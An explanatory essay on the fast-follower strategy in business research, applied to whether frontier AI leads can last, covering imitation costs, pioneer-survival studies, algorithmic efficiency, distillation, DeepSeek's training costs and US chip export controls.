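# The Fast Follower Strategy and Whether Frontier AI Leads Can Last

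## What a fast follower is and why following can pay

A fast follower is a firm that enters a new market soon after another firm, called the pioneer or first mover, has shown that the product works, and that uses what the pioneer revealed. The follower gives up the chance to have the market to itself for a time, but it spends less and takes less risk. Management researchers have studied this tradeoff since the 1960s, mostly in physical goods such as copiers, drugs and soft drinks. In the 2020s people began to apply the idea to artificial intelligence, where a handful of companies build the most capable systems and rivals offer nearly as capable ones some months later, often at a lower price.

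Whether such a lead can last depends on the kind of lead. A company can have the most capable AI model without having the most customers or revenue. A country can stay ahead of another while its firms trade places every few months. The business research is mainly about commercial leads, meaning customers and revenue, so applying it to capability or to countries requires some care.

### Who counts as first

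*First-mover/pioneer strategies*, a 2012 handbook chapter by the management scholars Lieberman and Montgomery, gives the usual definitions. A pioneer is the first firm to enter a new market with a commercial product, or one of the first few if several enter almost together. Inventing the technology or building the first prototype doesn't make a firm a pioneer. A fast follower enters after the pioneer has shown that the market is viable, but before the pioneer can scale up and consolidate. A late entrant comes after that. Their example of a successful late entrant is Google, which entered internet search several years after the pioneers and early followers and took over the market with better technology.

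Lieberman and Montgomery admit that these labels are "often somewhat arbitrary". Everyday usage is looser still. The Collins dictionary defines a *fast follower* as a company that is quick to pick up other companies' good ideas, with no condition about timing.

Much of the arbitrariness comes from how one defines the market, and Xerox is the standard disputed case. In 1993 Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis, whose history of 36 product categories found that nearly half of pioneers failed, classed Xerox as a later entrant in copiers. Lieberman and Montgomery object that Xerox was the pioneer in *plain-paper* copiers, and that Golder and Tellis defined the market too broadly. Xerox was a follower if plain-paper copying was a better version of a product that offices could already buy, and a pioneer if it was a new product. Xerox succeeded either way, so the definition of the market determines whether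 its success counts for followers or for pioneers.

Whether a firm counts as a pioneer also depends on the country and the product generation. Gordon's was the gin pioneer in Britain, while Beefeater was the first to establish a premium segment in the United States. Samsung did not start the memory-chip business, but once it had built up its technical skills, it entered each new generation of chips before its rivals and earned high prices until they arrived. Samsung is a follower if the market is all memory chips, but a serial pioneer if each generation is a separate market. Because new generations of AI come out so quickly, the choice of market definition can determine whether a company counts as a pioneer or a follower before anyone looks at the evidence.

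### From Levitt to "fast follower"

The case for following goes back at least to 1966, when Theodore Levitt of Harvard published "Innovative Imitation" in the *Harvard Business Review*. Levitt held that imitation was more common than innovation and was the more usual route to growth and profit. *Fat Copycats*, the first chapter of Oded Shenkar's book *Copycats*, opens with this remark. Levitt also wrote that people "often mistake innovation for what is really imitation", a line quoted in an Imperial College London article on copying as a business strategy. His main complaint was that even well-run companies that planned their innovation carefully had no comparable process for imitation. He called their imitation "random, accidental, and reactive", as quoted in *Imitation Strategies*, a later chapter of Shenkar's book.

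Economists soon modeled the strategy formally. In a later paper on growth theory, Segerstrom credits William Baldwin and Gerald Childs with a 1969 model in which firms choose between innovating and imitating. Their paper's title, "The Fast Second and Rivalry in Research and Development", uses "fast second", a term related to "fast follower".

"Fast follower" is harder to date. The dictionary entry *fast follower*, from A Way with Words, a radio programme about language, quotes *The Australian* from October 2006. The quotation introduces the phrase with "sometimes known as", which suggests it was already familiar, so the term must be older than that. The follower in the quotation is Australia, as a buyer waiting for mass-market take-up overseas to bring down the cost of networks, handsets and modems. "Follower" has therefore been used for at least twenty years to describe both later users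 of a technology and rival makers.

The standard advice from business schools and consultants through the 1970s and early 1980s was still to be first, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*. Then Montgomery and Lieberman (1988), in *First Movers Advantages*, reviewed the existing research to identify what the advantages were. They collected no new data, but other scholars have cited the paper more than 6,500 times, largely because it gave the field a list of mechanisms to argue about. By 2012 the two had turned the list into a rule of thumb that anyone who claims a first-mover advantage without naming the mechanism behind it should be treated with suspicion.

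### What protects a pioneer, and what helps a follower

The 1988 paper had three such mechanisms, and its authors added a fourth, network effects, ten years later.

The first is technology that the pioneer can keep to itself through patents, secrecy or accumulated experience. The economist Teece, in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, gives petrochemical catalysts as a strong example. A catalyst's most important properties come from its physical structure, and a chemist can't work out how to make it by analysing the finished product, so the owner of a plant built around one has to keep buying from the firm that developed it. Teece puts the Simplex algorithm, a mathematical procedure for allocating resources, at the other extreme because it is almost impossible to protect.

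A pioneer can also take scarce assets before anyone else wants them. These may be mineral deposits or shop sites, but Lieberman and Montgomery think a place in the customer's mind may matter most. They cite a study of discount grocers in Trondheim, Norway, where the first movers kept an advantage even though the chains' stores were essentially alike.

Switching costs make it harder for customers who have already bought to leave. Airlines create them deliberately with frequent-flyer programmes, but they can also arise without anyone designing them, as when a customer's staff training and software fit only one supplier's machine. Network effects arise where a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. On eBay, a pioneer that lasted, buyers and sellers attracted each other.

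Later entrants also have four advantages, which Lieberman and Montgomery say are often stronger than the first mover's.

Followers free-ride. The pioneer pays to educate buyers and to find out what can be built, and much of that knowledge leaks. Apple's Macintosh succeeded with many of the key ideas of Xerox's office computer, including the mouse and icons, while Xerox's own machine failed. (Whatever Xerox was in copiers, here it was the pioneer, and it lost.)

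Followers can also see which designs succeed before committing to one. De Havilland put its Comet jet airliner into service well before Boeing's 707, but the Comet had technical and commercial flaws. De Havilland had already committed to production and could not switch to the layout that Boeing made standard, and Douglas took second place behind Boeing. Researchers call such a standard layout a dominant design, and a follower that enters just as it emerges avoids paying for the experiments that led to it.

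The technology may also shift. Digital Equipment Corporation pioneered the minicomputer and failed when personal computers arrived. Incumbent inertia makes such shifts worse, because a successful pioneer has money invested in existing plants, fears undercutting its own sales, and is often slow to notice the threat. The semiconductor maker Transitron, for example, gave too little attention to silicon as it replaced germanium.

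These lists explain why a pioneer might lose, but not who profits instead. Teece has the best answer. Once a dominant design exists and the technology is easy to copy, firms compete on price, and the profit goes to whoever has the factories, distribution and after-sales service, which he calls complementary assets. The British company EMI developed the CAT scanner, perhaps the greatest advance in radiology since X-rays, and introduced it in the United States in 1973. Within six years it had lost the lead, and by the eighth year it had left the business. IBM's 1981 personal computer contained no advanced technology, but IBM had shipped more than 500,000 by the end of 1984. Teece thought at the time that IBM might have eclipsed Apple for good. Makers of cheaper compatible machines then took the market from IBM, much as IBM had taken it from the pioneers, so it is risky to declare any of these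 contests over.

Complementary assets are also why Lieberman and Montgomery generally advise start-ups to pioneer fundamentally new markets and established firms to follow. But a follower needs to do its own research well before it enters, to build absorptive capacity, which is the ability to recognise a useful idea and put it to work. A firm that starts preparing only when the pioneer succeeds may find the market already full.

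### What copying costs

In 1981, Edwin Mansfield, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, and two colleagues published the first real measurement of how much a follower saves. They collected data from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms on what 48 new products cost their innovators and what it cost to imitate them legally. The imitation cost covered applied research through to plant, equipment and marketing start-up, including the cost of inventing around any patent. Mansfield (1984) reported in *R&D and Innovation* that imitators, on average, spent about 65% as much as the innovator and took about 70% as long. Rivals copied about 60% of the patented innovations within four years.

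The 65% figure has long been cited, but it is less reliable than it looks. In a fuller account, *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield notes that the ratio was below 40% or above 90% for about half the products. For one product in seven, copying was no cheaper than inventing, often because the innovator had practical know-how that no patent disclosed. For 14 of the 48 products, no imitator had yet appeared, so the innovating firm supplied an estimate. Lieberman and Montgomery's chapter attaches the 65% to patented innovations, but Mansfield's average covers all 48 products. The sample was also made up of major firms in the northeastern United States that made physical products more than forty years ago, so the figure is only a starting point for discussing software or AI.

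The firms estimated that a patent raised the cost of imitation by a median of only 11%, though in prescription drugs it was about 30%. Cheap imitation also seemed to make it less likely that a few firms would dominate an industry, and Mansfield found this relationship surprisingly close. Innovators still launched products they knew others could copy, mostly because they expected to make money even after the imitators arrived.

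### A worked example

That last point depends on how long the pioneer has the market to itself. *Winning by Being the First to Market... or Second?* (Haines, Chandran and Parkhe, 1989) describes the choice as one between lead time for the pioneer and lower costs for the follower, and some made-up numbers illustrate the tradeoff.

Suppose a pioneer spends 100 to develop a product with a ten-year life. It earns 20 a year while it is alone, for *L* years, and 10 a year after a follower arrives. The follower spends 65, Mansfield's average, and earns 10 a year from year *L* to year ten. Then:

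- Pioneer's net gain: 20*L* + 10(10 − *L*) − 100 = 10*L*
- Follower's net gain: 10(10 − *L*) − 65 = 35 − 10*L*

Leading pays better only if *L* is more than 1.75 years. The two firms earn the same after year *L*, so the pioneer's solo income of 20 a year has to make up the 35 that the follower saved. This threshold is sensitive to the cost of copying. It rises to three years if the follower spends 40 and falls to six months if the follower spends 90.

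If there is also a 20% chance that the product fails and earns nothing, the pioneer's expected gain falls to 0.8(100 + 10*L*) − 100, or 8*L* − 20, because it spends its 100 either way. The follower spends its 65 only if the product works, so its expected gain is 0.8(35 − 10*L*), or 28 − 8*L*. The threshold rises to three years. With a six-month lead, the pioneer expects to lose 16 and the follower expects to gain 24.

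Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study of 46 major product innovations in which the average time before competitors entered the market fell from nearly 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for innovations from 1967 to 1986.

This arithmetic leaves out discounting, which would favour the follower because it spends its money later. At a discount rate of 10% a year, and with no risk of failure, the threshold rises from 1.75 years to about three. Switching costs would favour the pioneer, because the customers it signed up while alone would not divide evenly afterwards. Several followers would hurt every firm. If two arrived together and the three firms split the 20 a year equally, neither follower would recover its 65 unless both had entered within three months of the pioneer. If the lead exceeds 3.5 years, even a single follower can't cover its costs and should stay out.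 The pioneer then keeps the full 20 a year for the decade and nets 100, so a long lead can be worth far more than a few extra years of solo income.

### Some terms from AI

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. *Compute* is the calculation, done on specialised chips, needed to train or run a model. A model's *weights* are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model without paying to train it. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and sell access, so customers and rivals see only the outputs. A rival can still train its own model on those outputs, which is called *distillation*.

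## What the business evidence shows about pioneers and followers

In the 1980s the evidence seemed to favour pioneers. Much of it came from PIMS (Profit Impact of Market Strategies), a database in which managers reported on their own businesses. Among 371 established consumer-goods businesses, pioneers averaged a 29% market share, early followers 17% and late entrants 12%, according to a survey of the research by Robinson, Kalyanaram and Urban (1994), *First-Mover Advantages from Pioneering New Markets*. In industrial goods, pioneers also averaged 29%, early followers 21% and late entrants 15%.

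Urban, Carter, Gaskin and colleagues (1986), in *Market Share Rewards to Pioneering Brands*, found a similar pattern in separate data on packaged goods such as chewing gum and fabric softener. They fitted a statistical model to 82 brands in 24 categories and checked it on 47 more brands in 12 others. If advertising and positioning were equal, the second brand to enter would get 71% as much market share as the first, the third 58% and the fourth 51%. The *n*th brand's share is roughly the pioneer's divided by the square root of *n*. In a market with four brands, the pioneer would have about 36% and the last to enter about 18%. To catch up by advertising alone, the second brand would have to keep spending 3.4 times as much as the pioneer.

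### The missing failures

*Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) argued that three flaws in the data made pioneers look better than they were. Both databases covered only surviving businesses, so the averages left out pioneers that had failed. Both also relied on someone at each firm to say when it had entered the market, sometimes decades later, when people at a dominant firm may have come to believe that it was first. Finally, PIMS defined a pioneer as "one of the pioneers", which can fit several firms in the same market, and 52% of the firms in PIMS put themselves in that group.

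Golder and Tellis used accounts written at the time, from 450 articles and 125 books. This matters because people today may credit the wrong company as the pioneer. In one of their examples, the magazine *Financial World* described Howard Johnson's in 1967 as the "pioneer in restaurant franchising", a description most readers today would guess referred to McDonald's.

Golder and Tellis studied 50 product categories. Fourteen, including soap and tea, were too old for anyone to identify the first seller, which left 36 for detailed analysis. Of these, 17 were fairly recent consumer products, 12 came from a list of categories whose leaders had barely changed between 1923 and 1983, and seven were chosen because they had famous pioneers. The selection therefore favoured pioneers. They counted a pioneer as failed if sales under its original brand name ended. They also tracked the *early leader*,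 the firm with the largest market share while the market was first growing quickly.

| | Pioneers, all 36 categories | Early leaders, all 36 | Pioneers, 16 post-war categories | Early leaders, 16 post-war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% | 44% | 6% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% | 7% | 20% |
| Still led the market | 11% | 53% | 6% | 44% |

Survivor bias, the distortion from leaving out failures, accounts for about half of the gap in average market share between these pioneers and the ones in PIMS. The 10% average counts the 17 failed pioneers as having no share. The 19 survivors averaged 19%, still well below the 29% in PIMS.

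Golder and Tellis attributed most of the remaining gap to mislabelled firms. Their early leaders had an average market share of 28%, almost the same as the self-described pioneers in PIMS, so they suspected that many of those "pioneers" were early leaders that had entered later. They couldn't check this firm by firm because the PIMS data were proprietary.

### Who counts, and compared with whom

The early leaders' results make a follower's prospects look better than they are. An early leader is a firm that was already leading when the market took off, so the table leaves out every follower that entered and failed. Golder and Tellis removed survivor bias from the pioneers' results, but a similar bias remains in the followers' results. A firm deciding whether to wait can't know whether it will become an early leader or fail.

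A fairer comparison is between pioneers and all the firms that entered soon after them. In 167 American markets for industrial goods that opened between the 1960s and the 1980s, 66% of pioneers survived at least ten years, against 48% of early followers. Much of the difference came from the pioneer's time alone in the market. The gap shrinks from 18 percentage points to 7 when survival is counted from the year the first follower arrived. Followers had the best chance of surviving if they entered about two years after the pioneer. These markets all lasted at least a decade, so the data still leave out pioneers of products that nobody wanted.

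Whether pioneers outlast followers also depends on how new the product is. *Order of market entry and survival risk*, a doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, found that 184 pioneers with incremental innovations had significantly higher survival rates than 298 early followers. When the product was really new, however, the 55 pioneers did no better than the 101 followers.

Robinson and colleagues objected to how Golder and Tellis had defined several markets besides Xerox's. Robinson and Urban had both worked on the earlier studies that Golder and Tellis criticised. In light beer, Golder and Tellis named Trommer's Red Letter as the pioneer, which a small Brooklyn brewer sold for about six weeks in 1961. Robinson and colleagues said that a firm counts as having entered a market only once it reaches a competitive scale, which would make Miller Lite the pioneer. They also counted Kodak as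 the pioneer in cameras for amateurs and Hershey as the pioneer in chocolate bars. Eight such changes raise the number of pioneers still leading from four to twelve of the 36.

They have a point about Trommer's, since six weeks in Brooklyn is too little to test pioneering. But excluding firms that never reached scale also excludes many failures by definition. Golder and Tellis had warned that if categories are narrow enough, every leader can count as the pioneer of something, and no evidence could count against pioneering. Even with all eight changes, two-thirds of the pioneers had lost the lead.

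### Profit and the problem of skill

Market share is easier to measure than profit, but the choice of measure affects the results. According to UCLA Anderson Review, VanderWerf and Mahon (1997) found that studies using market share were far more likely to report an advantage for pioneers. When the researchers excluded market share and several other design choices they questioned, no advantage remained.

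In *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage?*, Boulding and Christen (2003) found in the PIMS data that pioneers were, on average, more profitable than later entrants for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. Pioneers kept their usual advantage with customers, but their higher average costs eventually outweighed it. Patents, a strong market position and a lack of learning by consumers all helped pioneers, and together could make the profit advantage last. For many products, 12 to 14 years is most of their commercial life, so the later disadvantage may arrive too late to matter. Because the study relies on PIMS data, it can't show what happened to pioneers that failed.

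Simple averages from PIMS show no sign of a long-term disadvantage for pioneers. Among the mature consumer-goods businesses, Robinson and colleagues found that pioneers earned 25% on their investment and early followers 19%. About 80% of these businesses had been in their markets for at least twenty years. Boulding and Christen probably reached a different result because they treated order of entry as something firms choose, and adjusted for it.

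The adjustment matters because firms don't enter markets in a random order. A company with an excellent research laboratory is more likely to be first, and might have done well whenever it entered. In a simple comparison, its success would look like a result of timing. The error can also go the other way, because a company that is good at manufacturing and marketing may prefer to follow, which makes following look more beneficial than it is. Ideally, researchers would compare how a pioneer did with how the same firm would have done had it waited, but nobody can observe the second outcome. Cirik and Makadok proposed in 2023 that researchers build this comparison into their studies, according to UCLA Anderson Review.

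Statistical corrections haven't settled the question. Robinson and colleagues describe work in which controlling for firms' skills increased late entrants' disadvantage in market share, so earlier studies may have understated pioneers' advantage in market share. This is consistent with Boulding and Christen, since a firm can win more customers and still earn less from them. Timing seems to explain little about profit. In the mature PIMS businesses, order of entry alone accounted for 18% of the variation in market share among consumer-goods firms and 9% among industrial ones, but only 2 to 3% of the variation in returns.

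Lieberman himself now thinks that "on balance, first-movers don't do well". He also considers the problem of the dead pioneers unsolved.

### Shorter head starts

Pioneers get a shorter head start than they used to. In *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, Agarwal and Gort (2001) found that the average wait before a competitor entered the market had fallen to 3.4 years. They attributed the fall largely to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, which reduced the pioneer's cost advantage, and also to growing markets.

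The 3.4 years is the time until a competitor enters, and catching up can take much longer. Huff and Robinson (1994), in *The Impact of Leadtime and Years of Competitive Rivalry*, studied surviving brands in 34 categories of frequently purchased consumer goods. The longer the pioneer's head start, the larger its market share advantage, and second entrants took more than two decades to close the gap. A short head start therefore reduces a pioneer's advantage but doesn't necessarily eliminate it.

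A change of technology can end a pioneer's advantage early. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2016 study of European mobile operators by Gomez, Lanzolla and Maicas, in which the pioneers of 2G lost their advantages in market share and profit when 3G arrived. Lieberman and Montgomery say that newcomers can most easily leapfrog a pioneer when products improve quickly and customers largely agree on which ones are better. Both conditions hold to a fair degree in AI, where new models appear every few months and many buyers want the most capable one they can afford.

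### Applying the evidence to AI

The successful followers in Golder and Tellis's study were mostly not very fast, though people often cite it as proof that fast followers win. On average, early leaders entered 13 years after the pioneer, or five years after it in the post-war categories. Even five years is a very long gap in AI, where followers can be months behind.

Golder and Tellis think the early leaders succeeded by spotting an opportunity and committing large resources to it, rather than by copying cheaply. They also think this spending may have made the market take off in many categories. This is an interpretation, since they didn't measure the effect of advertising, price or quality. MIT Sloan Management Review's *First to Market, First to Fail?*, which also uses the historical method, lists five factors behind lasting leadership, none of which is speed or low cost: vision, persistence,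 commitment, innovation and the use of existing assets.

*Late Mover Advantage* (Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi, 1998) provides more direct evidence on copying by modelling the sales of 13 drug brands in two categories. Late entrants that brought an innovation grew faster than the pioneer, won more repeat purchases and made the pioneer's marketing less effective. Late entrants without an innovation had smaller potential markets, fewer repeat purchases and less effective marketing than the pioneer. In both categories, an innovative late entrant had overtaken the pioneer, so the study can show how this happens but not how often. Still, it suggests that an AI company that only reproduces the leader's model shouldn't expect the success of Golder and Tellis's early leaders, though it might still make money if copying is cheap enough.

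The other difficulty is that most of these studies measure market share, which can be a poor guide to who has the better technology. Robinson and colleagues cite a study of 29 drugs that faced generic substitutes after their patents expired. The original brands kept 63% of the market on average while charging more than twice as much as the generics. Money market funds are also easy to imitate, but Lieberman and Montgomery report average shares of 29.2% for the first fund to enter, 19.2% for the second and 5.7% for the third.

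An AI company could likewise keep most of its customers after a rival matched its best model, so market shares don't show how long the rival took to catch up.

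## How AI developers catch up at lower cost

The case that AI leads erode starts from the idea that rivals can soon reproduce each frontier model for less than it cost its developer. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) makes one version of it: the leading labs' costs kept multiplying while the gap between their models and the best open-weight ones kept shrinking. The argument is about capability, and it rests on four premises:

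1. A capability costs less to reach once someone has shown it.
2. The knowledge of how to reach it spreads to rivals.
3. Rivals can get enough chips, and enough access to the leader's models, to use that knowledge.
4. The leader doesn't pull away in the meantime.

A rival with the right knowledge stays behind if it has no chips or if the company it is chasing improves faster.

### What it costs to match a model later

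Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly algorithmic efficiency, the capability achieved with a given amount of training compute, has been rising. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into one capability score, *C*, for each model. They assumed that *C* = *k* log *F* + *b*, where *F* is training compute and *b* reflects the quality of the algorithms. They estimated *k* by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

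At that rate, matching a model takes about 64% of its training compute after three months, 41% after six and 17% after twelve. The three-month figure is close to Mansfield's 65% for physical products, but this calculation covers only the final training run, not the experiments before it.

The sixfold rate is also very uncertain. The three families of Meta models imply gains of about fivefold, fourfold and twentyfold a year, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. A follower that waits six months needs half the original compute if the rate is fourfold, and 22% if it is twentyfold.

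More seriously, the calculation assumes that the follower learns the improvements. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates the advances that all developers share from those that belong to one company. Shared advances raised efficiency 7.5-fold over the period studied, while developers' own techniques created differences of up to 61-fold in the compute needed for the same capability. A follower that knows only the shared methods could therefore miss most of the reduction in compute. The paper also finds that compute requirements fell most below the frontier, by as much as 8,000-fold for modest capabilities.

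Small developers may also gain less from the improvements they learn about. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), most of the efficiency gains up to 2023 came from switching to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and from better balancing model size and training data. Both changes improve efficiency more at larger scale, so they have favoured companies with more compute.

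Staying near the frontier is still expensive, even as the relative cost of catching up falls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the cost of developing leading models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and projects that the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if this continues. At the sixfold rate, a follower six months behind a $1 billion run would still need over $400 million. As long as it stays six months behind, its costs will grow as fast as the leader's.

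*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) makes the most important objection to the view that cheaper training will end AI leads. It describes two effects of efficiency gains, whether from better algorithms or cheaper chips. The *access effect* lowers the price of a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* raises the performance that any given budget can buy, including the leader's.

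Suppose a leader has ten times as much compute as a follower, and both use methods that improve sixfold a year. The follower reaches the leader's present level in about 15 months (log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.29 years). By then the leader has advanced by the same amount, so the follower eventually gets each capability but stays 15 months behind.

The gap can close if extra performance stops being useful. Pilz and colleagues give the example of software that reads handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and left leaders little room to improve. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) presents a more optimistic outlook for small developers in general. In its model, they catch up in the long run as long as some progress is shared, though secret advances could slow them down a lot. The first premise therefore looks sound for any particular capability, but it gives a follower no way to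 overtake a leader that keeps spending more.

### How the knowledge reaches rivals

The simplest way to catch up is to use published research, but the leading American companies have largely stopped publishing their methods. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. They think efficiency gains now spread mainly when employees change companies.

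Chinese developers publish more. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper introducing a model trained to reason through problems at length, explains the training method and lists approaches that failed. Rivals can use such a list to avoid paying to repeat the failures. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) thinks the way Chinese labs build on one another's work is a real advantage over Silicon Valley, where friends share technical secrets in conversations after work.

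Developers can also catch up by building on models whose weights have been released. Developers that release weights often withhold the training data and other components, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes, so a rival may be able to adapt a model but not rebuild it. Adapting a model can still save a lot of work. DeepSeek built its smaller reasoning models on weights that Alibaba and Meta had released.

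Where the weights are closed, rivals can still use distillation, which usually works like this:

1. The developer collects questions that call for the skill it wants.
2. A stronger model, the teacher, answers them, ideally showing its reasoning.
3. The developer discards bad answers. It can check maths against known solutions and run code against tests.
4. The developer trains a weaker model, the student, to predict the teacher's answers piece by piece. Each adjustment to the student's weights makes the teacher's text a more probable response to the question.
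5. The developer tests the student on questions it hasn't seen.

With a closed teacher, the developer can't see the probabilities it gave to alternative words, so the student learns only from the text.

### What distillation transfers

An early test was discouraging for followers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on roughly 90,000 examples of ChatGPT's output, mostly conversations that users had shared online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of these models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and general problem-solving, the models did no better than before the extra training, and sometimes worse. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and the raters often missed their errors.

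Adding more imitation data made little difference, but starting from a larger base model helped. Narrow imitation also worked much better than broad imitation. A model trained on about 6,000 ChatGPT-generated examples of one kind of factual question quickly approached ChatGPT's accuracy on such questions.

DeepSeek's results from 2025 are far more favourable. It used R1 to produce about 800,000 examples, three-quarters of them reasoning problems, and trained a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on them. For comparison, it trained the same base model for more than 10,000 steps with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these scores:

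| Test | 32B model, own reinforcement learning | 32B model, distilled from R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (maths) | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. DeepSeek started with a stronger base model and used far more examples. It also tested the kind of reasoning those examples covered, so its experiment was closer to the narrow imitation that worked in 2023. Distillation seems to transfer the skills shown in the examples if the student model is capable enough to learn them.

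Distillation did not produce a student model equal to its teacher on any of the four tests. DeepSeek's researchers call it "economical and effective", but they think going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Their comparison also leaves out the cost of building R1, which had to exist before it could be distilled. DeepSeek could read all of R1's reasoning, whereas the developer of a closed model decides how much of its reasoning to show.

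Distillation may also be losing importance. Lambert suspects that constant distillation explains much of how open models have kept up, but he expects it to matter less as reinforcement learning grows, because models then learn more from their own attempts than from a teacher. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a more basic limit. In its mathematical model, a follower advances through its own research and through knowledge that spreads from the leader, but it loses that second source once it gets in front.

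### The DeepSeek episode

DeepSeek released R1's weights in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI introduced o1, the first reasoning model of this kind. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 against o1's 79.2%, but trailed on GPQA Diamond, 71.5% to 75.7%. The release caused alarm that China was catching up and briefly sent US stock markets down, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

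R1's reputation for being cheap rests on a figure that is mostly the cost of training another model, DeepSeek-V3. *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, for example, puts R1's training cost at under $6 million. That matches the figure in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) for V3, the general-purpose model that DeepSeek later turned into R1. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. Turning V3 into R1 took another 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same price.

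Neither the V3 nor the R1 cost figure includes salaries. The V3 report says its figure excludes earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The R1 figure counts only H800 time, so it leaves out DeepSeek's earlier tests of its methods on a smaller model, which used other chips.

The chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3 look plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to predict about 2.5 million hours, close to the 2.8 million reported. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on better chips and performed about as well as V3 or worse, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). So DeepSeek trained a strong model with about a tenth of the chip time Meta used for a comparable one.

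DeepSeek's total leaves out what it spent on working out how to train the model. That amount is unknown, but such costs add up. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an openly documented American model, reports testing four values of the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, on 256 chips each for 36 hours. That is about 37,000 chip-hours, or $74,000 at $2 an hour, to choose one setting for one stage of training. A follower with a good published recipe can skip some of these experiments. The costs missing from DeepSeek's total are therefore among those that following could reduce most, and the DeepSeek episode can't show how large that saving is.

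### Access to models

In 2026 the leading American labs accused Chinese developers of distilling their models on a large scale. Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and OpenAI also reported distillation, according to *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations article reports more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude and attributes them all to DeepSeek, but the total may cover all three companies that Anthropic accused. In September Anthropic linked nearly 200 million more exchanges to suspected campaigns involving Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

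These counts come from companies that compete with the developers they accuse, and outsiders can't inspect the traffic. The counts also measure how much text was transferred, which is a poor guide to how much capability was transferred.

In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek says that it trained V3's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add OpenAI's output in the final phase of that training. It acknowledges that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. This account doesn't address the 2026 allegations about Claude, but it suggests that a leader's outputs can reach rivals through the open web even when nobody sets out to collect them.

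Reuters searched more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for evidence of distillation, and published its findings in November 2026 in a story carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training an Alibaba model. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Reuters also found companies building software to automate distillation, and government documents that encourage it as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers.

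The review shows that distillation is common in Chinese industry, but this doesn't prove that it caused China's progress. A US official told Reuters that officials in Washington believe industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. When US officials raised the matter in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to train competing models.

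### Access to chips

DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the company's problem was "bans on shipments of advanced chips", never money. A shortage of chips also limits how many customers a developer can serve. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it admitted that it lacked the chips to offer the largest version to most customers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tightened the limits further. Chinese companies had been able to use Nvidia chips without importing them, through data centres outside China. The rule requires licences for their use of large amounts of advanced US computing power in those data centres. The threshold is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The News International. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 in under two months on 2,048 H800s. The same job would take about five months on 750 similar chips,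 and newer models are much larger.

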